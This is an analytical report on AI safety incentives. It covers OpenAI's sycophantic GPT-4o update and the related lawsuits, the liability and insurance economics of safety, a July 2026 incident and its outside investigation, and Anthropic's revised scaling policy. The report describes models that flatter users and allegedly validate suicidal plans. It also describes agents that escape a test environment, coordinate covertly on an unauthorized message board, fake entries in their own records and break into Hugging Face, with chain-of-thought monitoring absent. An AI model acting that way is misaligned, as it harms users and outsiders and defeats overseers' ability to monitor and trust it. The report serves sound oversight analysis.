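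OpenAI launched the new version because of positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Approval ratings can miss a serious problem. Suppose an update pleases an extra 5% of users but seriously harms one in 10,000. In a test with 10,000 people, about 500 more would be satisfied and one would be harmed, and that person might also have pressed thumbs-up. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so the same rate of harm would affect 50,000 people.

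In its account, OpenAI mentions no deadline or rival and describes no one knowingly dropping a promised test. On that evidence, the launch was a misjudgment rather than a cut corner, though the evidence comes from the company itself. The case also complicates the argument that bad products lose customers, because the defect, sycophancy, was part of what users liked. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

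### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the flattery update. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

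In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the parents allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. They also make allegations about the company's decisions:

- Altman knowingly sped up the launch of GPT-4o and bypassed critical safety protocols, at a time of competition from Google and others.
- Employees overrode recommendations to delay the launch, and investors pressed for speed.
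- Five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced its rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to keep the conversation going.
- In February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

An OpenAI representative confirmed that the preparedness tests took one week. That does not establish that anyone bypassed a protocol or knew that the model was dangerous to vulnerable users. The parents have sued the employees and investors as "John Does" because they do not yet know their identities, so this part of their case depends heavily on OpenAI's internal records.

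OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. PC Gamer reported that, in a public statement about its November 2025 court response, the company said the original complaint had quoted selectively from the chats and that the response included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". OpenAI gave the court the complete transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check either account against them. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected to OpenAI's argument that Adam had broken its terms of use.

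Seven more lawsuits, filed in California courts in November 2025, accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 a judge combined 12 cases, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding and paused them until a new judge could take over. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

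State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more attorneys general on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also accuse it of rushing releases with insufficient testing and breaking a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Iowa added a count over OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents, and the states cite the company's admissions about a later incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

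On December 1, 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. The rulings so far concern procedure, and it remains an allegation that OpenAI improperly shortened its testing.

### How liability could make safety pay

Liability requires a company to pay for harm it is legally responsible for, which can encourage safety work before any accident happens. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to estimate how likely the harm is, how much it would cost, and how much a given precaution would reduce the risk. It saves money by taking any precaution that costs less than the payments it expects to avoid.

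Suppose an extra month of testing costs a company $40 million and reduces the chance of a $1 billion harm from 10% to 4%. The testing prevents an expected $60 million of harm, so it is worth doing. The company has a financial reason to do it only if it would otherwise have to pay for most of that harm. In the last row of the table, the same testing instead reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%.

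| Situation | Expected harm prevented | Expected payments the company avoids | Does $40 million of testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims recover all their losses | $60 million | $60 million | Yes |
| The cause is hard to prove, and victims recover half | $60 million | $30 million | No |
| Many people lose a little each, and they recover a tenth | $60 million | $6 million | No |
| The disaster costs $100 billion, and the company has $20 billion | $100 million | $20 million | No |

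The cases against OpenAI show why it can be hard to prove that short testing caused a harm. The Raines claim both strict product liability and negligence. Strict liability depends mainly on whether the product was defective, even if its maker was careful. Negligence depends on whether the maker took reasonable care, so the length and quality of testing matter more. But the preparedness tests were designed to find catastrophic risks. Even if a jury decided that one week was unreasonably short, OpenAI could argue that a second week of the same tests would have found nothing about conversations with a suicidal teenager. The alleged changes to the self-harm rules are easier to connect to the death.

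Proof is even harder when the direct cause of the harm is another person's crime. A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech, a defense the widow disputes in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

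These suits also show an advantage of liability over customer choice, since people can sue over harm even if they have no subscription to cancel. In December 2025 the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified her son's delusions before he killed her, Fortune (2025) reported. A federal judge later let related claims proceed, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The judge decided only that the federal case did not have to give way to a similar one in state court. Families of people injured or killed in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have filed seven more suits alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter to the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026).

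Other harms are small but spread over many people, such as the poor tax advice and damage to users' critical thinking that the attorneys general complain about. Few people would hire a lawyer over either, and many would never notice the harm. A class action or a state's lawsuit can combine many small claims, but somebody still has to detect the harm and estimate its size.

A company can't pay more than it owns. According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion within a year of GPT-4o's launch, so damages for a single death would not exhaust its resources. A severe pandemic that began with help from an AI model could cost far more than any vendor owns. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay what a court might order, and such a company has little financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that it couldn't pay for. Even a company that could pay in full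 might rush if doing so won it enough of the market, as in the earlier two-firm example.

Lawsuits can change a company's behavior before any verdict. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if a teenager may be in distress. Bad publicity may have contributed as much as the prospect of damages. Liability can also discourage openness, since plaintiffs can quote an admission such as "the wrong call" in court. A company's lawyers may therefore want testers to write down fewer of their doubts, which would make careless work harder to find.

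### When insurers would monitor vendors well

Insurance can solve the problem of limited assets, but it also creates moral hazard because the insurer bears the losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers would reduce harm despite this. An insurer can inspect a customer's safety work, charge more for greater risk, leave the customer to pay part of each loss, refuse cover to a company that does not follow a safety code, or fund safety research. Insurance reduces risk overall if these efforts lower it by more than the cover raises it.

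In the table's example of a $100 billion disaster, much depends on what the insurer can see. Suppose the law requires the company to insure against the full loss, and an insurer able to cover that loss charges a premium equal to the expected loss.

| What the insurer does | Premium without extra testing | Premium with extra testing | Saving from $40 million of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the testing and prices the risk | $300 million | $200 million | $100 million |
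| Cannot tell whether the company tested | $300 million | $300 million | None |

The company gains a net $60 million by testing if its insurer is well informed. If the insurer is uninformed, the company has even less reason to test than it had without insurance, because testing while uninsured at least reduced the risk to its own $20 billion.

Trout sets out two conditions for insurance to make companies more careful. First, something must already be causing them to take too little care, or insurers would have nothing to correct. Trout finds several such causes in frontier AI, including the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that partly benefits rivals. Second, insurers must have the means and the motive to push for more care, which depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works. Critics point to insurers that set prices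 too low to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information. An insurer competing for AI vendors' business could have the same reason to be lenient as a private car-testing station, since both need to attract customers.

To avoid this, Trout proposes a single specialized insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters and so have a reason to want them to be careful. The law would require cover only for catastrophic risks. It would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurance company that the developer itself owns, because the developer would still bear the risk.

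Trout writes that such an insurer is unlikely to appear without government action, and insurance policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks it would cover. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer with a commercial interest in the subject, but the company did not fund the research.

Trout expects insurance to help less with small risks and with accidents that harm a product's own buyers, because market forces already give the seller a reason to be careful there. The flattery update fits that assumption poorly, since the people at risk were OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI launched the update because they approved of it. An insurer covering chatbots would therefore need to consider expert testers' comments as well as user ratings.

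## Warnings and investigation in OpenAI's July 2026 incident

OpenAI launched the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users although some expert testers had noticed that something was off. A year later, the company failed to act on more specific warnings. In July 2026, its models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other organizations. The public knows much more about OpenAI's decisions in this incident than about GPT-4o's week of testing, because OpenAI and a group of outside researchers both published reports, and the New York Times saw internal emails.

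### The emails about monitoring

Months before the incident, two employees wrote to top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of their abilities. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The Times published the exchange in September 2026, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) is a shortened reprint.

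The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns. The employees, who did not have permission to speak publicly, told the reporters that OpenAI then added no security protocols. Independent security researchers also told the Times that they had found ways to read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company initially disregarded their reports.

OpenAI's reply appears in a Chinese-language summary of the article, 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers report. He added that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and had slowed some of its AI development.

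### Signals between May and July

In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI described what its staff had noticed before and after the intrusion. The models were working as agents, meaning they used software tools to carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Continued training and testing |
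| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline, closed the known holes, and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Continued testing |
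| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a security breach | Asked Hugging Face, as one of its customers, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–21 | A new security alert | Began stopping the tests after about five and a half hours, linked them to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on July 21 |

The June 27 alert worked as intended. It led responders to the right evaluation, where they saw that the agents were communicating through a channel they were not supposed to have. The failure came afterward, when staff had to decide whether this was serious enough to interrupt a test.

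On July 5 the evidence was stronger and OpenAI did more, but it treated the problem mainly as a security breach to fix. By July 8, a day after the tests resumed, agents had reached the internet by another route. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board and did not see the significance of agents communicating with each other. Other employees had known about the board for up to six weeks.

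OpenAI discovered its own part in the Hugging Face intrusion nine days after it began. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company's monitoring never alerted the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI learned of the breach from Hugging Face's announcement and at first wondered whether it was a victim too.

OpenAI's two accounts, both published on August 26, differ slightly on how far its staff were at fault. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," and in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have." The second wording is an admission of fault, since it means that a reasonable response to the same information would have come sooner. The blog post also states that weak handling of early warnings contributed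 to the incident.

### Which safeguards were off

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the evaluation. Its public products have filters, called classifiers, that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. A model that refuses to hack would score badly on a hacking test however skilled it was, so OpenAI removes the filters to measure a model's full hacking ability. It then uses the result to decide what protection the model needs before release.

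This is a sound reason for removing the filters, but a weaker one for leaving out other protections. In its products, OpenAI gives models standing instructions to stay within bounds and offers an "auto-review" system in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to break into computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Some of these protections might also lower a model's score, but an instruction to attack only the assigned target need not make the model worse at attacking it.

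The reason is even weaker for the lack of monitoring. OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning, known as chain of thought, for signs of misbehavior. It ran this software on many of its most important training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company could have measured the models' full hacking ability with the monitor running, because a monitor that only alerts a human does not change what a model can do.

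OpenAI says its monitoring had historically concentrated on internal coding rather than research tests. That does not explain why anyone accepted the gap. Cost may have been part of the reason, since monitoring long tests uses computing power, and OpenAI says it is now devoting significantly more computing power to this.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate probably overstates what the older software could have done, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors, partly by focusing on the kinds of behavior seen in this incident. Even so, it suggests that the employees who complained about monitoring had identified an important weakness.

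### The training pause and the new rules

OpenAI shut down the internal research model that had done most of the hacking. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. OpenAI moved staff to security and safety, and said the changes had come at great cost.

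Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or nearly $6 million an hour, so even the higher figure is less than three hours of that spending. The delay to its research probably cost far more, though OpenAI has not given a figure.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that the length of the delay was not important as long as companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios cautioned that market pressure would help decide how long such efforts lasted. OpenAI had resumed its tests two days after finding the July 5 break-in, when no one outside the company knew about the break-in.

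The new alert rules may outlast the pause. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If the most serious kind of alert goes off, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The company has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

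On June 27, a test could continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the new rule, a test can continue after a serious alert only if responders show that the alert is harmless. Suppose a pause costs OpenAI $100,000 and one serious alert in 100 would otherwise lead to an incident that costs it $15 million. Pausing for all 100 alerts costs $10 million and saves $15 million. Now suppose that only one alert in 1,000 is real, but the incident would also do $100 million of harm to outsiders. Pausing for all 1,000 alerts costs OpenAI $100 million and saves it only $15 million, but it makes sense for society because it prevents $115 million in total losses. A company that counts only its own losses would therefore ignore alerts that outsiders would want it to act on.

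Outsiders bore much of the harm in July. The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and obtained credentials for its live systems. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for full details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected, so ChatGPT's users had little reason of their own to punish OpenAI by leaving.

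### Whether OpenAI cut corners

The exchange about monitoring comes close to meeting every part of the definition of cutting corners. Employees judged that the tests needed better monitoring and told the executives, whose reported answer was about the release schedule.

The executives' reasons matter because companies can legitimately overrule a worried employee. In the earlier Halden AI example, the head of safety skipped a disputed test after considering the risk and recording the reasons. If OpenAI's executives had replied that the existing monitoring was adequate, and explained why, this would look like a similar disagreement. Replying that the models must come out on time does not address the risk the employees raised.

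The case against the company has gaps. The executives may have said more than the Times reported, and two employees' opinion is weaker evidence than a finding by the people responsible for security. It is also unclear how closely the emails relate to the tests that went wrong. About 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch date depended directly on it. Release dates mattered more for models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5%. Better monitoring of tests would plausibly have covered both kinds of model.

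The case against OpenAI would be stronger if the company had broken a promise, but there is little evidence that it did. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts saw the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's safety framework attaches commitments to such levels. But that does not show that the company had recognized the danger before July or had promised to monitor this kind of internal test.

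The missed signals fit the definition less well than the emails do. The on-call staff on June 27 seem to have misjudged the danger, and the leaders on July 5 lacked information that others in the company had. Neither case looks like a knowing decision to trade safety for speed, unless evidence emerges that someone kept the tests running to protect a schedule. But a definition that depends on knowledge is lenient toward a company whose warnings do not reach its leaders. OpenAI's managers were responsible for the reporting system as well as for the decisions they made with the information it provided.

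Competitive pressure explains the executives' answer better than inability does. 杨 relates that Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a fast-growing lab more intent on beating its rivals than on strengthening its infrastructure. Inability explains part of the intrusion, since OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and the agents got through it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. It does not explain why monitors were missing, since OpenAI was already using them elsewhere.

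The evidence that OpenAI is more careless than its rivals is mixed. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their most capable systems left test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. The Times found the largest number of worrying episodes at OpenAI, but the count depends on how hard each company looks for them and how much it discloses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed poor controls and careless training at OpenAI but added that its rivals were not much better.

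### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI faced public demands for an explanation almost at once. On July 23 its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, saying the company was still investigating. The next day a spokesperson promised a technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let in investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. No law required this, though public pressure may have made it hard to refuse.

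Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits for their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, following its usual policy, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the data.

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such cases, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the evaluation had contributed to the agents' behavior. All seven concerned the models: which ones took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies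 were out of scope.

Published accounts differ on which dates OpenAI allowed the investigators to examine. Forlini gives July 7 to July 13, as does Greenblatt (2026) in a summary of the team's own work. According to the full report, OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but almost all the records the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

On either reading, the investigation could not establish whether OpenAI had cut corners. The late May warning was outside the permitted dates. The June 27 and July 5 decisions were within them, but none of the seven questions covered how OpenAI's staff had responded to warnings. The investigation was closer to a study of how the company's models had behaved than to a third-party audit, which would check a company's safety claims and practices. The main evidence on management came a month later, from the emails in the Times.

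### What more data changed

The investigators' access improved with each visit. Most of their evidence came from transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning.

| Visit | Data available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
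| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, with more time to study the message board | The transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity, about 30% by OpenAI's later estimate |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts, covering over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board | A much fuller account, including proof that agents had faked some entries in their own records |

OpenAI had planned only the first visit. If the work had ended there, the investigators would have based their report on records that OpenAI's staff had selected, which covered less than a third of the relevant activity. They would also have missed the faked entries, which appeared in about 7% of the transcripts they eventually reviewed. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding "shifted greatly"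 on the final visit.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the early transcripts to mislead. When the investigators first asked for a broader set, they offered to go ahead without it if they could state the limitation, and OpenAI accepted because gathering the data would take substantial time. OpenAI then repeated the investigators' check on a larger sample, confirmed that much was missing, and invited them back to see a nearly complete set, though OpenAI decided each time what they could see.

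The three investigators had two days, far too little time to read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. So they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The investigators found that the model made errors and sometimes described malicious behavior too charitably. They noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out.

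The investigators had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant that the investigators could study only what the model had already done, and could not run it again under different conditions to see what had caused the behavior.

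OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the work. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how the research model was trained and used. In return, the investigators could say whether the cuts mattered, and they stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

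### Praise for the access, and doubts about independence

Wijk and colleagues called OpenAI "very forthcoming" in answering questions and sharing additional data, and considered the exercise an "excellent precedent" for investigating similar incidents. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own staff were still working out what had happened, and let them analyze the material up to ten times as fast as before. The resulting report was unflattering, showing that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

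Jackson and Ford, writing for the publication Transformer, also credit OpenAI for bringing in outsiders and call the three researchers some of the most respected in their field. They allow that there may have been good reasons to limit what the researchers could see, but object that OpenAI chose them and set those limits while it had personal, institutional and financial interests at stake. OpenAI also decides what to do about the findings.

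A reader's comment on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accuses OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter suggests that when an incident is sufficiently serious, the law should force AI companies to accept an investigation like those the US National Transportation Safety Board conducts into plane crashes.

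The investigators disclosed a less obvious limit on their independence, which is that METR needs good relations with AI companies to do its work. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that these concerns affected some of their judgments during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Unlike a private car-testing station, METR did not risk losing a fee, but OpenAI could grant or refuse it access.

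OpenAI later dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact for the investigation, along with two other safety researchers. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, recounts the dismissals and gives their side of a dispute over the reasons.

The investigators and their critics are closer on voluntary access than the praise suggests. After the report came out, Cotra wrote that nobody should have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily. Proposals for mandatory audits rest on the same view. She warned that this incident was far larger and more complex than any earlier one of its kind, and that another jump of the same size could be very dangerous. A company that has such an incident can still offer investigators worse terms than OpenAI did, or refuse them access entirely.

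## Anthropic's changed safety promises and its delayed training run

If competitive pressure explains much of OpenAI's conduct, it should also affect a company with a stronger commitment to safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the obvious test. Its founders came from OpenAI, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes their aim as showing that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

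In September 2023 Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework for frontier models. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. These frameworks are largely unilateral promises. A company's rivals don't have to match its framework, and the company can rewrite it.

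### What the promise to pause required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025, was the last version before the major change. In it, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy was a set of if-then rules that specified which safeguards a model needed if it had a given dangerous capability.

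One such capability was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological or other weapons of mass destruction. A model that could do this needed defenses that withstood persistent attempts at misuse and enough security to stop most criminals from stealing its weights. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below the danger level, it had to treat the model as having reached that level.

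Anthropic could use temporary measures if the full safeguards weren't ready, as long as they protected people equally well. If that was impossible, it promised to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or to delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. Anthropic expected to need these harsher steps rarely. It put the safeguards for this level in place in May 2025 and later called the cost reasonable.

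In a footnote to the promise, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a rival reached a danger level without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reasoning was that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that in the 2023 version this exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in 2024.

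### What replaced it

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
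| Safeguards are not ready | Use equivalent temporary measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of comparable models | Delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| Rivals are careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic has not promised to follow the industry recommendations |
| AI can greatly speed up AI research | Protect the weights from state-level thieves; show that risks from misaligned models are acceptable | Work on ambitious security projects, monitor internal development and publish an assessment; the stronger requirements are industry recommendations |
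| Public reporting | Summaries of capability and safeguard reports when a model is deployed | A risk report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic kept its existing protections but weakened its promises about future, more dangerous models. Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless, but now it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead.

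In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. In each risk report, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain how it compared itself with those rivals, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, though these are "not hard commitments". An outside review of a risk report is required only if the report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. Otherwise, as Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

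### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

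A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the later training delay argues, using illustrative numbers, that stopping alone is a bad bet for Anthropic if AI development has an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60% chance with anyone else. The argument depends entirely on that difference. Executives at other companies could believe the same about themselves, which would give every company a safety reason to keep going.

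In a post about the revision, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons that better fit the inability explanation. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. A report by RAND, a research institute, had also found that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

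Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger level, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. They first reacted badly to the revision and then came to a more favorable view. In their account Anthropic had three choices:

- keep the promise, pause when necessary and fall behind;
- keep the promise but use the exit, which would tempt it to understate its own contribution to the risk;
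- drop the promise and explain why.

They prefer the last, because a company should not leave a promise in place if it won't follow it. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since doing so will now attract less outrage. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra disclosure. They think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

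The revision was not cutting corners in the sense used here, because Anthropic changed its promise openly, without waiting for a launch that would have broken it. People who had trusted the old promise still had grounds for complaint. Many believed the commitment to pause was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for failing to correct them. The change log in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 8, 2026. Customers and recruits can't safely reward a company for a promise about future models if the company may change the promise before those models exist.

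### Promises that depend on rivals

The earlier example of two firms competing for a market worth 100 helps show why a one-sided promise is hard to keep. Suppose one firm makes such a promise and keeps it, and would pay only for its own losses in an accident.

| The firm's promise | Firm's payoff if the rival is careful | Firm's payoff if the rival goes fast | Rival's payoff from being careful | Rival's payoff from going fast |
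|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful whatever the rival does | 50 | 20 | 50 | 78 |
| Careful only if the rival is | 50 | 48 | 50 | 48 |

A firm that promises always to be careful earns 20 against a fast rival, but could have earned 48 by going fast too. Its promise also makes going fast more attractive to the rival, which can now earn 78 that way. If the firm instead promises to be careful only if its rival is, the rival gains nothing by going fast, because the firm will do the same, and both do slightly better by being careful.

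This works only if the firm can see what its rival is doing in time to respond. The rival must also trust the firm to stay careful, even though the firm could earn 78 by secretly breaking its promise. Restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models depended on the same two conditions.

Anthropic's conditional promises, in an appendix to the 2026 policy, are weaker than the promise in the table. The strongest apply to "highly capable" models, which could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

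- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every rival is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
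- **One rival has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these clearly requires a delay when the race is close and one rival is careless, which is when the race models predict the most danger. One secretive company could also release Anthropic from its promise to match careful rivals, because Anthropic would not have strong evidence about every rival. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. In effect, its policy provides for more care when Anthropic is ahead than when rivals are close, as the pressure explanation predicts.

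Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have left themselves room to weaken their safeguards if a rival is less careful. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind was less specific in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's conditions therefore give outsiders more to check.

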